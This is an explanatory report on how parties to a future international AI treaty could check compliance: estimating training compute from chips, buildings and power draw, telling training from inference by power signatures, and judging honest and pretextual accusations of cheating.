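# Ambiguous AI activity and pretextual accusations under AI treaties

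## What an AI agreement would limit and what an accusation would claim

Governments have started to discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) with each other, and researchers have worked out what an international agreement limiting it might contain. Any such agreement would need a way to check whether its members comply. That is hard because most of what one state can see of another's AI work has an ordinary explanation. A government that buys many specialized chips, or lets a company build a data center with a huge power connection, may be doing so for a forbidden project or for a commercial service. A state can exploit this ambiguity and use weak evidence to accuse a rival of cheating, for reasons that have little to do with AI, while a state that is cheating can point to the ordinary explanation and call the charge a pretext.

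### Training, inference and the machines that do both

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training is the computation that creates or changes a model by adjusting those parameters. The computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, without changing its parameters. A chatbot runs inference whenever it answers a question.

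Both kinds of work consist mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, and companies do both kinds on AI chips, processors designed to perform very many of these operations at once. A data center houses thousands of these chips, along with the network that connects them, the power supply and the cooling.

The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. The total for a run is roughly

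number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of running time.

Suppose, for illustration, that an operator has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and gets 40 percent of that speed in practice. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. With 2,000 chips, this takes about 145 days. The total would be the same if the 10,000 chips spent those 29 days answering customers' questions. Someone who knows only the number of chips and days can therefore work out the largest model the operator could have trained, but not whether it trained one.

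Most proposals start with chips because, as Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance*, chips are the only physical objects among the main inputs to AI (chips, data and algorithms), and physical objects are easier to control in a way that others can check. They are less hopeful about monitoring from a distance. Satellites and spies can show the broad outline of a rival's investment in chips and power, but states have no reliable way to learn in detail what another state computes without that state's help.

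Harack and colleagues cover five families of agreement. States could transfer knowledge, transfer resources such as chips, pool resources for a common goal, prepare together for emergencies, or regulate AI under shared rules. The accusations considered here would arise mainly under shared rules, where verification is least mature. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data center computation, but could after about five years of serious effort. If states signed earlier, neither an accuser nor an innocent state could prove its case until verification was ready.

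### The rules and what would break them

The simplest rule to state is a training threshold, a number of FLOP above which the parties either ban training runs or require them to be declared. A party violates a ban by carrying out such a run. Under a reporting duty the run is lawful, and a party violates the duty by leaving the run out of its declaration or misstating its size. In both cases an accuser has to show that a large run took place, but under a reporting duty the accused can still answer that it declared the run, or that what looked like one large run was several small ones.

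Negotiators would also have to decide which computation counts toward the threshold. One engineer might include the computation a model uses to produce practice answers during training, while another might exclude it as inference, so they could honestly disagree about whether the same run exceeds the threshold. Two of the pessimistic assumptions that Harack and colleagues adopt would make compliance even harder to judge. The first is that developers will be able to spread one training run over several distant data centers with little loss of efficiency, so no single site need look large enough to break the rule. The second is that better algorithms may quickly increase what a developer can achieve with a given amount of computation. The parties would then have reason to lower the threshold over time, which could prohibit training runs of a size they had previously allowed.

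Under a limit on chips owned, a state violates the agreement by having more chips than the agreed number, whatever it uses them for, and an inspector can in principle count them. But a state may own few chips at home and rent thousands abroad. American officials have faced this problem with export controls, the national rules on what companies may sell to foreign buyers. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese entities rent computing power. A treaty that counted only domestic chips would leave the same gap, and one that counted rented chips would need a way to identify who was renting them. There would also be more mundane disagreements, such as whether to count broken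 chips awaiting disposal or chips that a manufacturer has built but not yet shipped.

A rule of approval before deployment would require developers to test a model before deploying it widely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, gives the example of tests that measure how much a model would increase access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results point to an unmanageable risk, the developer has to reduce it, and show by further tests that it has done so, before large-scale deployment. A state would break such a rule if it let a developer skip the tests, release the model despite a bad result, or submit one model for testing and deploy another. When the product is a public chatbot, nobody will dispute that it was deployed, and the argument will be over which model is running and whether the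 tests were adequate. But if a ministry or an army uses a model internally, outsiders may not know that it has been deployed at all.

Baker and colleagues break the checking of all such rules into the same few tasks, and their list can also serve as a list of the things an accuser might claim:

- that the operator did not produce a declared model, or its outputs, in the way it stated;
- that a declared model, or the data or code behind it, lacks a property the rule requires;
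- that a known data center did work that nobody declared;
- that the state has a hidden data center, or a large scattered collection of chips.

The evidence needed depends on the claim. Both sides can examine the record of a declared run, but an accusation about a hidden data center may not give a location, which leaves the accused with nowhere to send inspectors. The scale of the activity also matters. Baker and colleagues analyze only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, and a treaty with the same scope would not cover a university's small cluster, however suspicious its work looked.

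A state could also be accused of refusing to cooperate with the checks, which Baker and colleagues note a state in breach might do. The parties could presume from the refusal that it had broken the substantive rule, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or they could define refusal as a procedural violation in itself. Without some such provision, a violator could stall forever. But an innocent state may have reasons to refuse too. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and a state with such work at the site being checked may accept suspicion rather than disclose it.

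None of these rules measures danger directly. Baker and colleagues point out that proving a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations does not show whether that limit addressed the risk people were worried about. A state may therefore correctly judge that a rival's new model is dangerous but wrongly accuse the rival of breaking the agreement.

### Four kinds of accusation

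Suppose state A publicly accuses state B of training a model above the threshold in a data center that B declared as a site for commercial inference. The accusation may be true or false, and A may or may not believe it, which gives four possible cases.

| | B broke the rule | B kept the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A believes the charge** | True charge | Honest mistake |
| **A does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true** | Pretextual charge that happens to be true | Pretextual charge that is false |

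If the charge is true, A's analysts study the site and correctly conclude that B is training there. The same study might also lead to an honest mistake. The analysts might see that the chips ran at full load for a month and take this for a training run, when the chips were busy serving customers of a popular new product.

A pretextual accusation is a charge of violation that the accuser makes for another purpose, without believing it or without caring whether it is true. A might want grounds for leaving the agreement or imposing new trade restrictions, and pick this data center because outsiders cannot see what happens inside. The charge is false if B was only serving customers there and true if B was training a forbidden model, but it is pretextual either way because A made it for another purpose and never tried to find out.

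The definition depends on what the accuser believes, regardless of what it stands to gain. Rivals nearly always gain something by catching each other cheating, so if a benefit to the accuser were enough to make a charge pretextual, violators could dismiss almost any charge a rival brought. A state that sincerely believes its charge is therefore making either a true charge or an honest mistake, even if it also welcomes the leverage in trade talks. Harder cases arise within governments. Intelligence analysts may report a moderate probability of a violation, and a minister may then announce it as a certainty. If the minister would have said the same whatever the analysts had found, the charge is pretextual, even though the analysts partly believed it.

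The two questions also call for different evidence. Data center records can help show what B did, while a leaked memo in which A's officials plan to wreck the agreement is evidence of A's motives and does not clear B. Likewise, B can prove that it trained nothing without proving that A lied. If A made an honest mistake, it may withdraw the charge when B produces convincing records. If A had another purpose, it has no reason to withdraw the charge, and the records are useful mainly for persuading the other members of the agreement.

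### Where diplomacy stands

As of late November 2026, no states appear to have a binding agreement that limits AI training. The United States and China have agreed only to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents.

In Manhattan on September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that each government warn the other of AI incidents grave enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty. The talks left out export controls on AI chips, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI, within their existing trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first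 dialogue on AI*, 2026).

The formal announcement came at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on September 25. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical. Both governments agree to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for the technology, and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Neither passage limits training, chips or deployment, or gives one side a right to ask about the other's data centers.

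On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri proposed going further, with the two governments next discussing what developers must do before they release a system. A rule requiring approval before deployment would build on those requirements.

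The closest thing to a shared rule so far covers military AI. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no AI system should act on its own in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They also have yet to decide which operations count as major. If one government accused the other of breaking the understanding now, there would be no agreed text to check the accusation against.

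The follow-up exchange was due by the end of November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The China-US AI dialogue begins") reported that both sides had confirmed it for November 27, but no public account seems to have appeared. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States, at least, seems unlikely to agree to a treaty with limits soon. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

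No such treaty is in force, so there is no record of states accusing each other of breaking one. The allegations so far mostly concern chips smuggled past export controls and American models copied by training new ones on their outputs. Bessent has also alleged that attackers use Chinese models in cyberattacks. Predicting how a treaty accusation would go means reasoning from cases like these and from the history of arms control, and neither fits exactly. The export-control cases involve many of the chips a treaty would cover, but export controls are American law, which China never agreed to, so China owes the United States no declarations or inspections under them. Arms control offers disputes between states that had signed the same text. Harack and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which became possible partly because negotiators had new ways to verify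 missiles. Unlike AI chips, however, those missiles had no large civilian market that could explain why a state possessed them.

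## What chips, buildings and power use show from outside

Governments can observe part of another country's AI program without that country's consent. They can follow chip sales and customs records, photograph construction from orbit, read building permits and sometimes learn how much electricity a site draws. These signs are weaker evidence when people often use the same kinds of chips, buildings and amounts of power for other purposes.

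Baker and colleagues rate how specialized the main resources are to large-scale AI. High-end AI chips are "relatively specialized", and the data centers that hold them are large enough to see. Electricity use also leaves a large physical trace, but it is only somewhat specialized, and only in some cases. Everyone uses electricity, but few buildings use as much in as little space as an AI data center, and the largest data centers often have their own substations or stand next to a power plant. Water is not specialized at all. Evaporative cooling takes about 1,800 to 2,900 liters per megawatt per hour, but data centers can use chillers instead, so low water use does not rule out an AI data center.

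These ratings compare large-scale AI with everything else. A treaty that limits training must also distinguish training from inference, and none of these resources is specialized to training. Epoch AI, a research organization that maintains public databases on AI hardware, defines an AI data center as one that may experiment on, train and deploy models.

### Chip sales and customs records

Chip companies do not consistently publish how many chips they sell, so analysts estimate the number from revenue. For Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the company's quarterly AI hardware revenue and the estimated prices of the chips it was selling at the time. Epoch then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips through October 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*,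 most of the resulting 90 percent confidence intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate.

If the same error applied to a single country, a best estimate of 300,000 chips would mean the true number could be anywhere from 200,000 to 450,000. That estimate would be precise enough to detect a state with three times its permitted number, but not one 10% over its cap. Estimates for a country are probably worse than those for a manufacturer, because a sale may be booked in one country and the chips shipped to another.

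Customs records track goods across borders, but under codes not designed for AI. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses the code for processors and controllers as a stand-in for AI chips, and counts $304 billion of world imports under it in 2023. According to World Trade Atlas, codes of this kind cover all sorts of processors, controllers, memory and computer assemblies. A country that started assembling laptops would therefore show a rise in imports similar to that of a country buying AI chips. Customs records also miss chips that a country makes for itself, which matters most for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing capacity as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

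A sudden surge in chip imports, far beyond what a region's declared facilities need, is a good reason to ask where the chips are, and the answer might show a violation. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) write in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that such a surge would indicate non-compliance. That seems too strong, because a company may stockpile chips when it expects new export restrictions, or take delivery before its building is ready.

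Even an exact count of chips would not show who uses them. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on. For example, SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Customers can also use many of the largest systems remotely, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), so a state could be accused over work that a foreign customer did on chips in its territory.

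### Buildings, permits and cooling equipment

AI data centers are hard to hide from satellites during construction. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database uses three features together to distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation. Cooling also helps distinguish AI from ordinary computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia where builders cleared three zones at the same time. Only two later had the cooling capacity typical of AI work.

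The cooling equipment gives an estimate of size as well. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a building can run only as many chips as it can cool. Analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans, and look up how much heat similar products remove. Then

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. To get the power of the whole facility at its peak, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better information about the site.

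For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers of two fans each, Epoch's model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity can be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch had another reference value, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of it. This range overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data. More usefully, 80 percent of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a state with 50 large sites, about ten estimates would then be off by more than that, and some of those would be too high.

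Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Analysts can also underestimate a site, because a standard Amazon data center has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of AI chips. A violator could choose such a design, though Epoch expects it to become less practical as chips draw more power.

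Permits and company statements narrow the range where they exist. Epoch had six sources for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. They put each building between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. Few suspected sites in a closed country would have that many sources. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements about a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with images of the site. In April 2025 the developer declared the steel structures complete, but images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel seems to have neared completion only around August. An accuser who relied on the press release would have dated the site's capacity months too early.

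Satellite images reveal less once a building is finished. Epoch judged that halls at Horinger were operating because cars were parked in front and the colors on the cooling fans were blurred, which suggests that the fans were turning. These signs show that the equipment was producing heat when the satellite passed, but not what it was computing. A finished hall may also be partly empty. Epoch's projection for one Horinger building assumes that servers will occupy about 76 percent of the racks, in line with the reported rate for the area.

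Pictures can prove a violation when the rule limits something visible. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the operator of Colossus in Memphis had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35. The operator began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. A treaty could similarly limit the number or size of buildings, but this would restrict commercial services as much as training.

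A site's absence from public lists is weak evidence that someone hid it. As of December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest may be in smaller facilities that nobody has yet looked for.

### Electricity and heat

The substation beside a data center limits how much power it can take from the grid. At the Colossus data center, the local utility had said that one new substation would supply 150 megawatts, and it was delivering 142. Another substation looked about the same size in satellite images, so an analyst could guess that it would also supply 150, which the utility later confirmed. Estimates based on the site's cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300.

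A substation or power contract sets the maximum power a site can draw, and a company may reserve far more than it needs at first because a larger connection can take years to obtain. The site's actual draw is better evidence, but harder to get. Wasil and colleagues suggest that states could obtain grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with their own devices. They believe an accurate figure for total energy could give a reasonable estimate of the FLOP performed, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, are more pessimistic about operators who try to make the power readings misleading, and conclude that power measurements alone constrain total FLOP only weakly. More frequent measurements might help distinguish kinds of work, but they usually require equipment at the site.

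Infrared sensors on satellites can detect heat from data centers. Wasil and colleagues consider this promising for finding concealed sites, but they give no margin of error. They also list ways to evade detection, such as building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. Smelters and chemical works also give off a lot of heat, so heat alone is poor grounds for an accusation.

Several innocent activities produce some of these signs, though few produce all of them.

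| Innocent activity | Chip purchases | Building and cooling | Electricity and heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial AI service | Same chips as training | Same | High, rising and falling with demand or nearly constant |
| Scientific simulation | Often the same chips | Similar | High for days or weeks |
| Bitcoin mining | Different machines | Similar substation, many fans | High and nearly constant |
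| Spare capacity | Chips in storage or idle | Full size | Well below the maximum |
| Equipment tests | No extra purchases | No change | Short periods at full load |
| Cuts requested by the grid | No extra purchases | No change | Sudden falls, then recovery |

Bitcoin mining is probably the easiest of these to rule out with a visit, because the machines perform one fixed calculation and cannot train a model. A mine may look much like a data center in satellite images, though. Simulation is harder to rule out, because weather or physics research may run on the same chips a treaty covers. Baker and colleagues suggest that an operator could move such work to ordinary processors, or do it with neural networks so that inspectors could check it as AI. Either change would take time and money, even if the laboratory had done nothing to cause suspicion.

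Commercial AI is the hardest case, since it can match every column.

### What a 100-megawatt load could mean

Suppose state A learns that a data center in state B has drawn 100 megawatts, cooling included, for 90 days. A's analysts do not know which chips are inside. They assume that each accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, which gives about 70,000 chips. If each can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and the operator gets 40 percent of that in practice, the total is

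70,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

This would be a very large training run. Kimpson and colleagues note that a US executive order temporarily required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a treaty might set its limit at a similar number. A could announce that B has used more than twice the limit.

The figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip is reasonable but a little low. Colossus has 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Nvidia's H100, which performs roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and other computing equipment when it lacks the manufacturer's figures. With that factor and the usual factor of 1.4 for cooling and other losses, each chip needs about 1.7 kilowatts, and the building would hold only 59,000 of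 them.

The type of chip matters more. A newer, GB200-generation Nvidia chip draws about 1,200 watts and performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, so the building would hold fewer chips but do more work, while with Huawei's chips it would do less. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger's 170 megawatts of IT power support the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. At the same ratio, a 100-megawatt facility would support the equivalent of about 34,000.

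The number format also matters, because a chip can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Epoch believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers. The 40 percent remains an assumption that outside observers cannot check directly.

| Assumption changed from the first calculation | Total over 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 × 10^26 |
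| 1.7 kilowatts per chip | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Newer Nvidia chips | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Huawei chips, at Horinger's ratio | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit numbers | 4.4 × 10^26 |
| 20 percent utilization | 1.1 × 10^26 |

The range widens when several assumptions change at once. Huawei chips at 20 percent utilization would perform about 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the former American reporting threshold, while newer Nvidia chips working with 8-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization would perform about 5.3 × 10^26. So the same electricity reading is compatible with totals that differ by a factor of about ten. If A had estimated the 100 megawatts from cooling equipment instead of measuring it, the error in that estimate would widen the range further.

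These totals cover computation of any kind, so B may have trained nothing. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion operations to process each token (a word or part of a word). The building in the first calculation could therefore process about 12 trillion tokens a day for customers. The number would be rather lower in practice, because inference often uses less of a chip's capacity than training does. A popular service that writes long answers could keep the building busy.

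B may also be doing both. If it set aside a quarter of the chips for training and served customers with the rest, it would still reach 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP in about a year. The customers and revenue would be real, and the total power draw might look no different from an honest company's.

Outside evidence is more useful for clearing small sites. Under the first set of assumptions, a 5-megawatt facility would need more than two years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and even with newer chips and 8-bit numbers it would need most of a year. A state accused of completing such a run there in three months could rebut the charge by citing the size of the site's power connection, if the accuser accepted that no other site had shared the work.

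## Telling training from inference

A meter that takes several readings a second can record how a data center's power use rises and falls, as well as its total use. Training and inference usually produce different patterns, known as workload signatures. In 2026 three groups of researchers tested how well these patterns distinguish the two, and got good results on ordinary examples. But some innocent work has nearly the same pattern as training, and some work fits neither category neatly.

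### What the chips do differently

Training repeats four steps for each batch of examples:

1. In the forward pass, the chips run the model on the examples and compare its outputs with the desired ones.
2. In the backward pass, they go back through the model and calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, note that this takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.
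3. If many chips share the job, each has worked on only part of it, so they exchange and combine their results.
4. In the parameter update, they shift the parameters slightly, and the next forward pass starts from the changed model.

Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, which needs only forward passes. For a model with 100 billion parameters, training takes about 600 billion operations per token and inference takes about 200 billion.

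The timing of a site's work can reveal this difference, but its total energy use does not. In training, chips draw a lot of power during the forward and backward passes and much less while they exchange results. They do this in step, because none can start the next round until the slowest has finished. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing data centers' power demand, large clusters can shed 80 to 95 percent of their load within a fraction of a second. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, estimate that computing fills 55 to 80 percent of each cycle. A cycle often takes about a second, though *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large jobs on Nvidia's H100 chips in which it took from one second to tens of seconds.

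A chatbot's workload is less regular. When a customer sends a prompt, the chips process all its tokens together in a short burst of intense calculation. They then generate the answer one token at a time and spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. The software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step, so the mix of work keeps changing and the facility's power use fluctuates irregularly.

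### Three experiments

Rahman and Tajdari used the sensors built into AI chips. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a meter for a whole facility (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026).

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
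|---|---|---|---|
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | 20 |
| Length of each window | 30 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Material | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 930 recordings on one chip | 200 simulated recordings each of training and inference, at each of six settings |
| Main result | 98.2 percent classified correctly | 97 percent classified correctly | At least 96 percent of training detected |

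Rahman and Tajdari's runs included the training of language models with up to 70 billion parameters, as well as scientific calculations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They recorded nine readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use. For each 30-second window, they calculated 166 quantities, such as how much the power varied and whether its pattern repeated. They gave these to a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests. On runs not used to build it, the random forest recognized 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the 30-second windows without training. Accuracy stayed above 99 percent on a chip model left out of the examples, so a verifier may not need a new detector for every new chip.

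But they used at most eight chips at a time and did not test a service that answers many users at once, which is probably what an accused operator would most often claim to be running. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so a verifier could trust them only if the chips were protected against tampering, as Rahman and Tajdari assume.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that problem by measuring the current outside the chip. For each of 17 openly available language models, they made ten recordings during inference and ten during each of three forms of training. They added 250 recordings of non-AI work, such as sorting numbers or copying data. They used a random forest to classify each recording as training, inference or non-AI work, and tested it on language models that were not in its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time.

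The clearest sign of training was the parameter update. The chip mostly moves data during this step, so its power draw dips briefly. The dip is visible even on a single chip, which has no others to wait for. Accuracy was still about 95 percent when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, but this left tens of thousands of readings per second, far more than a facility meter would take.

All these recordings came from the same chip, and every program ran in a continuous loop. The inference programs only read prompts and did not generate answers, so Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether their detector could distinguish a forward pass from a full training step with the same model. Chatbot traffic might be easier to distinguish from training, but they did not test that.

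Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a large facility, because companies keep them private, so they generated artificial ones. In the recordings meant to represent training, one large job made up 90 percent of the AI load, and its power fell by about 30 percent between computing phases. In the rest, inference replaced that job. Smaller training and fine-tuning jobs made up the other 10 percent in both cases.

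Their detector looks for a steady beat that may drift, since an overheated chip or a congested connection can slow the whole job. It divides each five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then picks one frequency per frame, so as to make this score as high as possible:

score = (sum of strengths − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

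The strength is the logarithm of the variation at the chosen frequency divided by the median variation across the band searched. Each move of 0.0625 cycles per second between frames counts as one step. Training scores well because its beat is strong in every frame and moves slowly. Inference also has a strongest frequency in each frame, but that frequency jumps at random, so following it takes many steps, which lowers the score. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that about 1 percent of the five-minute inference recordings exceeded it.

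The detector found all the training runs when drift was little or moderate, and 96 percent of them at the highest drift tested. A simpler test, which looks for a fixed frequency, found 98 percent without drift but only 23 percent with moderate drift. The detector also needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When the simulated meter averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32 percent. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster whose standard rack sensors average over one second, so a verifier might have to install its own meters.

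The false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute window holds only if real inference resembles the simulated kind. Kimpson and colleagues based the simulation on how serving software works but did not check it against measurements. The detector searches for beats between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second and was not built to find slower jobs, such as those that take tens of seconds per cycle. Some operators also smooth out power swings to protect the grid and their own equipment, which makes training harder to detect, and deliberate disguise lowers the detection rate further. A site that triggers no alarm may therefore still be training.

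### Innocent work that looks like training

A detector that looks for a regular cycle will find one whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that have a cycle similar to that of training but do not train a model, with 200 five-minute recordings of each. Three other detectors had perfectly separated ordinary training from ordinary inference, but each flagged at least 97 percent of the recordings of every load as training.

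This makes it misleading to quote one false-alarm rate for all innocent work. A site that serves ordinary chatbot traffic might set off an alarm in one window out of a hundred, while a site with regular batch jobs might set one off in nearly every window. Measuring the second site for longer would only produce more alarms, which an accuser could present as mounting evidence. But Kimpson and colleagues gave these loads a training-like cycle on purpose, so the 97 percent figure doesn't measure how common such loads are. Measuring that would take recordings from working data centers.

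Offline batch inference is probably the most important case. A company may want a model to translate an archive, or to answer 100,000 test questions before release. Nobody is waiting for a particular answer, so the operator can sort the requests into batches of similar size and run them one after another at full load. Each batch is a round of calculation followed by a transfer of data. If the batches take about the same time, the power draw rises and falls regularly. Kimpson and colleagues simulated an inference load that rose and fell by half, 0.9 times a second, and all three detectors flagged every recording. Real batches may be less regular, because documents and answers differ in length.

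A batch inference job can also look suspicious because it may run for days without customer traffic, and the company may be running it for its own use. An investigator would then find a busy data center with a regular pattern of power use and no visible customers, even though nobody was training a model. A violator could claim to be running such a job, and a facility meter would not disprove the claim. A probe on the chips might, because batch inference has no backward pass or parameter update.

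Servers that only read prompts raise a similar problem. Some companies use separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing answers, because the two tasks make different demands on the chips. At busy times, the group that reads prompts runs one forward pass after another at high power, much as chips do in the first part of a training step.

Rahman and Tajdari compared training with other workloads by counting operations per byte fetched from memory. They tested 286 non-training set-ups on an H100. Of these, 101, or 35 percent, fell within the range typical of training, and some that read prompts matched training almost exactly. They concluded that a verifier has to look at how the readings change over time.

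Even detectors that do this can fail. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, made new recordings on an H200 and used them to test two detectors that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The one that had learned from their original 930 recordings wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of the five-second windows of prompt reading, a part of inference, as training. The other had also learned from examples of disguised training and was better at catching it, but it flagged 100 percent of the prompt-reading windows. This is surprising, because all the inference that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded was prompt reading.

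The prompt-reading recordings came from a single run of about 14 minutes, with a much smaller model and slower measuring equipment, so it is hard to say what caused the difference. But a verifier would face the same uncertainty at a new site. Kimpson points out that the verifier could not have known from the two detectors which result to expect. A detector whose examples included this run flagged only 4 percent of it. That is an easier test, but it suggests that verifiers need recordings of each site's permitted work, which they could also use to check later readings directly.

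Non-AI programs can have a training-like cycle too. In a weather simulation, for example, each chip calculates the weather in one region for a short interval. The chips then exchange values along the borders between regions and calculate the next interval. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a non-AI loop with this kind of cycle, and their detectors flagged every recording of it.

Measurements at the chip seem to work better here. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector had to recognize 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle chip, and still reached 97 percent accuracy overall. Kimpson fitted a detector of the same type to his own recordings, and it raised no alarm during 57 minutes of non-AI work, though it had been trained on similar work on the same chip. Most of the non-AI programs in these two tests were simple operations, such as multiplying matrices. The best evidence on complete scientific programs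 comes from Rahman and Tajdari, who included 65 runs of scientific computing. A weather center that sets off a facility meter might therefore be able to clear itself by allowing measurements at its chips.

Sometimes a regular rise and fall in power draw comes from the chip's own power management. On an Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured one at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second, within the range their facility detector searches. It appeared whenever the load varied, but not when the chip was idle or under constant load. A simulated version set off all three detectors every time.

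That simulation probably exaggerates the problem for large sites. In training, the power draw of 10,000 chips rises and falls together, so the combined swing is 10,000 times that of one chip. The swings caused by power controllers on separate chips are out of step and partly cancel, so their combined swing should be only about 100 times that of one chip. Verifiers could also measure these cycles at each site beforehand and discount them, as gravitational-wave physicists do with known interference from their instruments.

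Equipment tests can be harder to distinguish than any of these. Engineers may run full training steps to check whether a new cluster is stable, then discard every update. No model changes, but the chips do nearly all the same work as in real training. Kimpson recorded such a run on the H200. His detector, which looks for departures from recorded permitted work, flagged every window, just as it did for real training. Better meters would not solve this, because the difference lies in what happened to the updates. The operator would need records showing that it discarded them.

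### Work that is partly training

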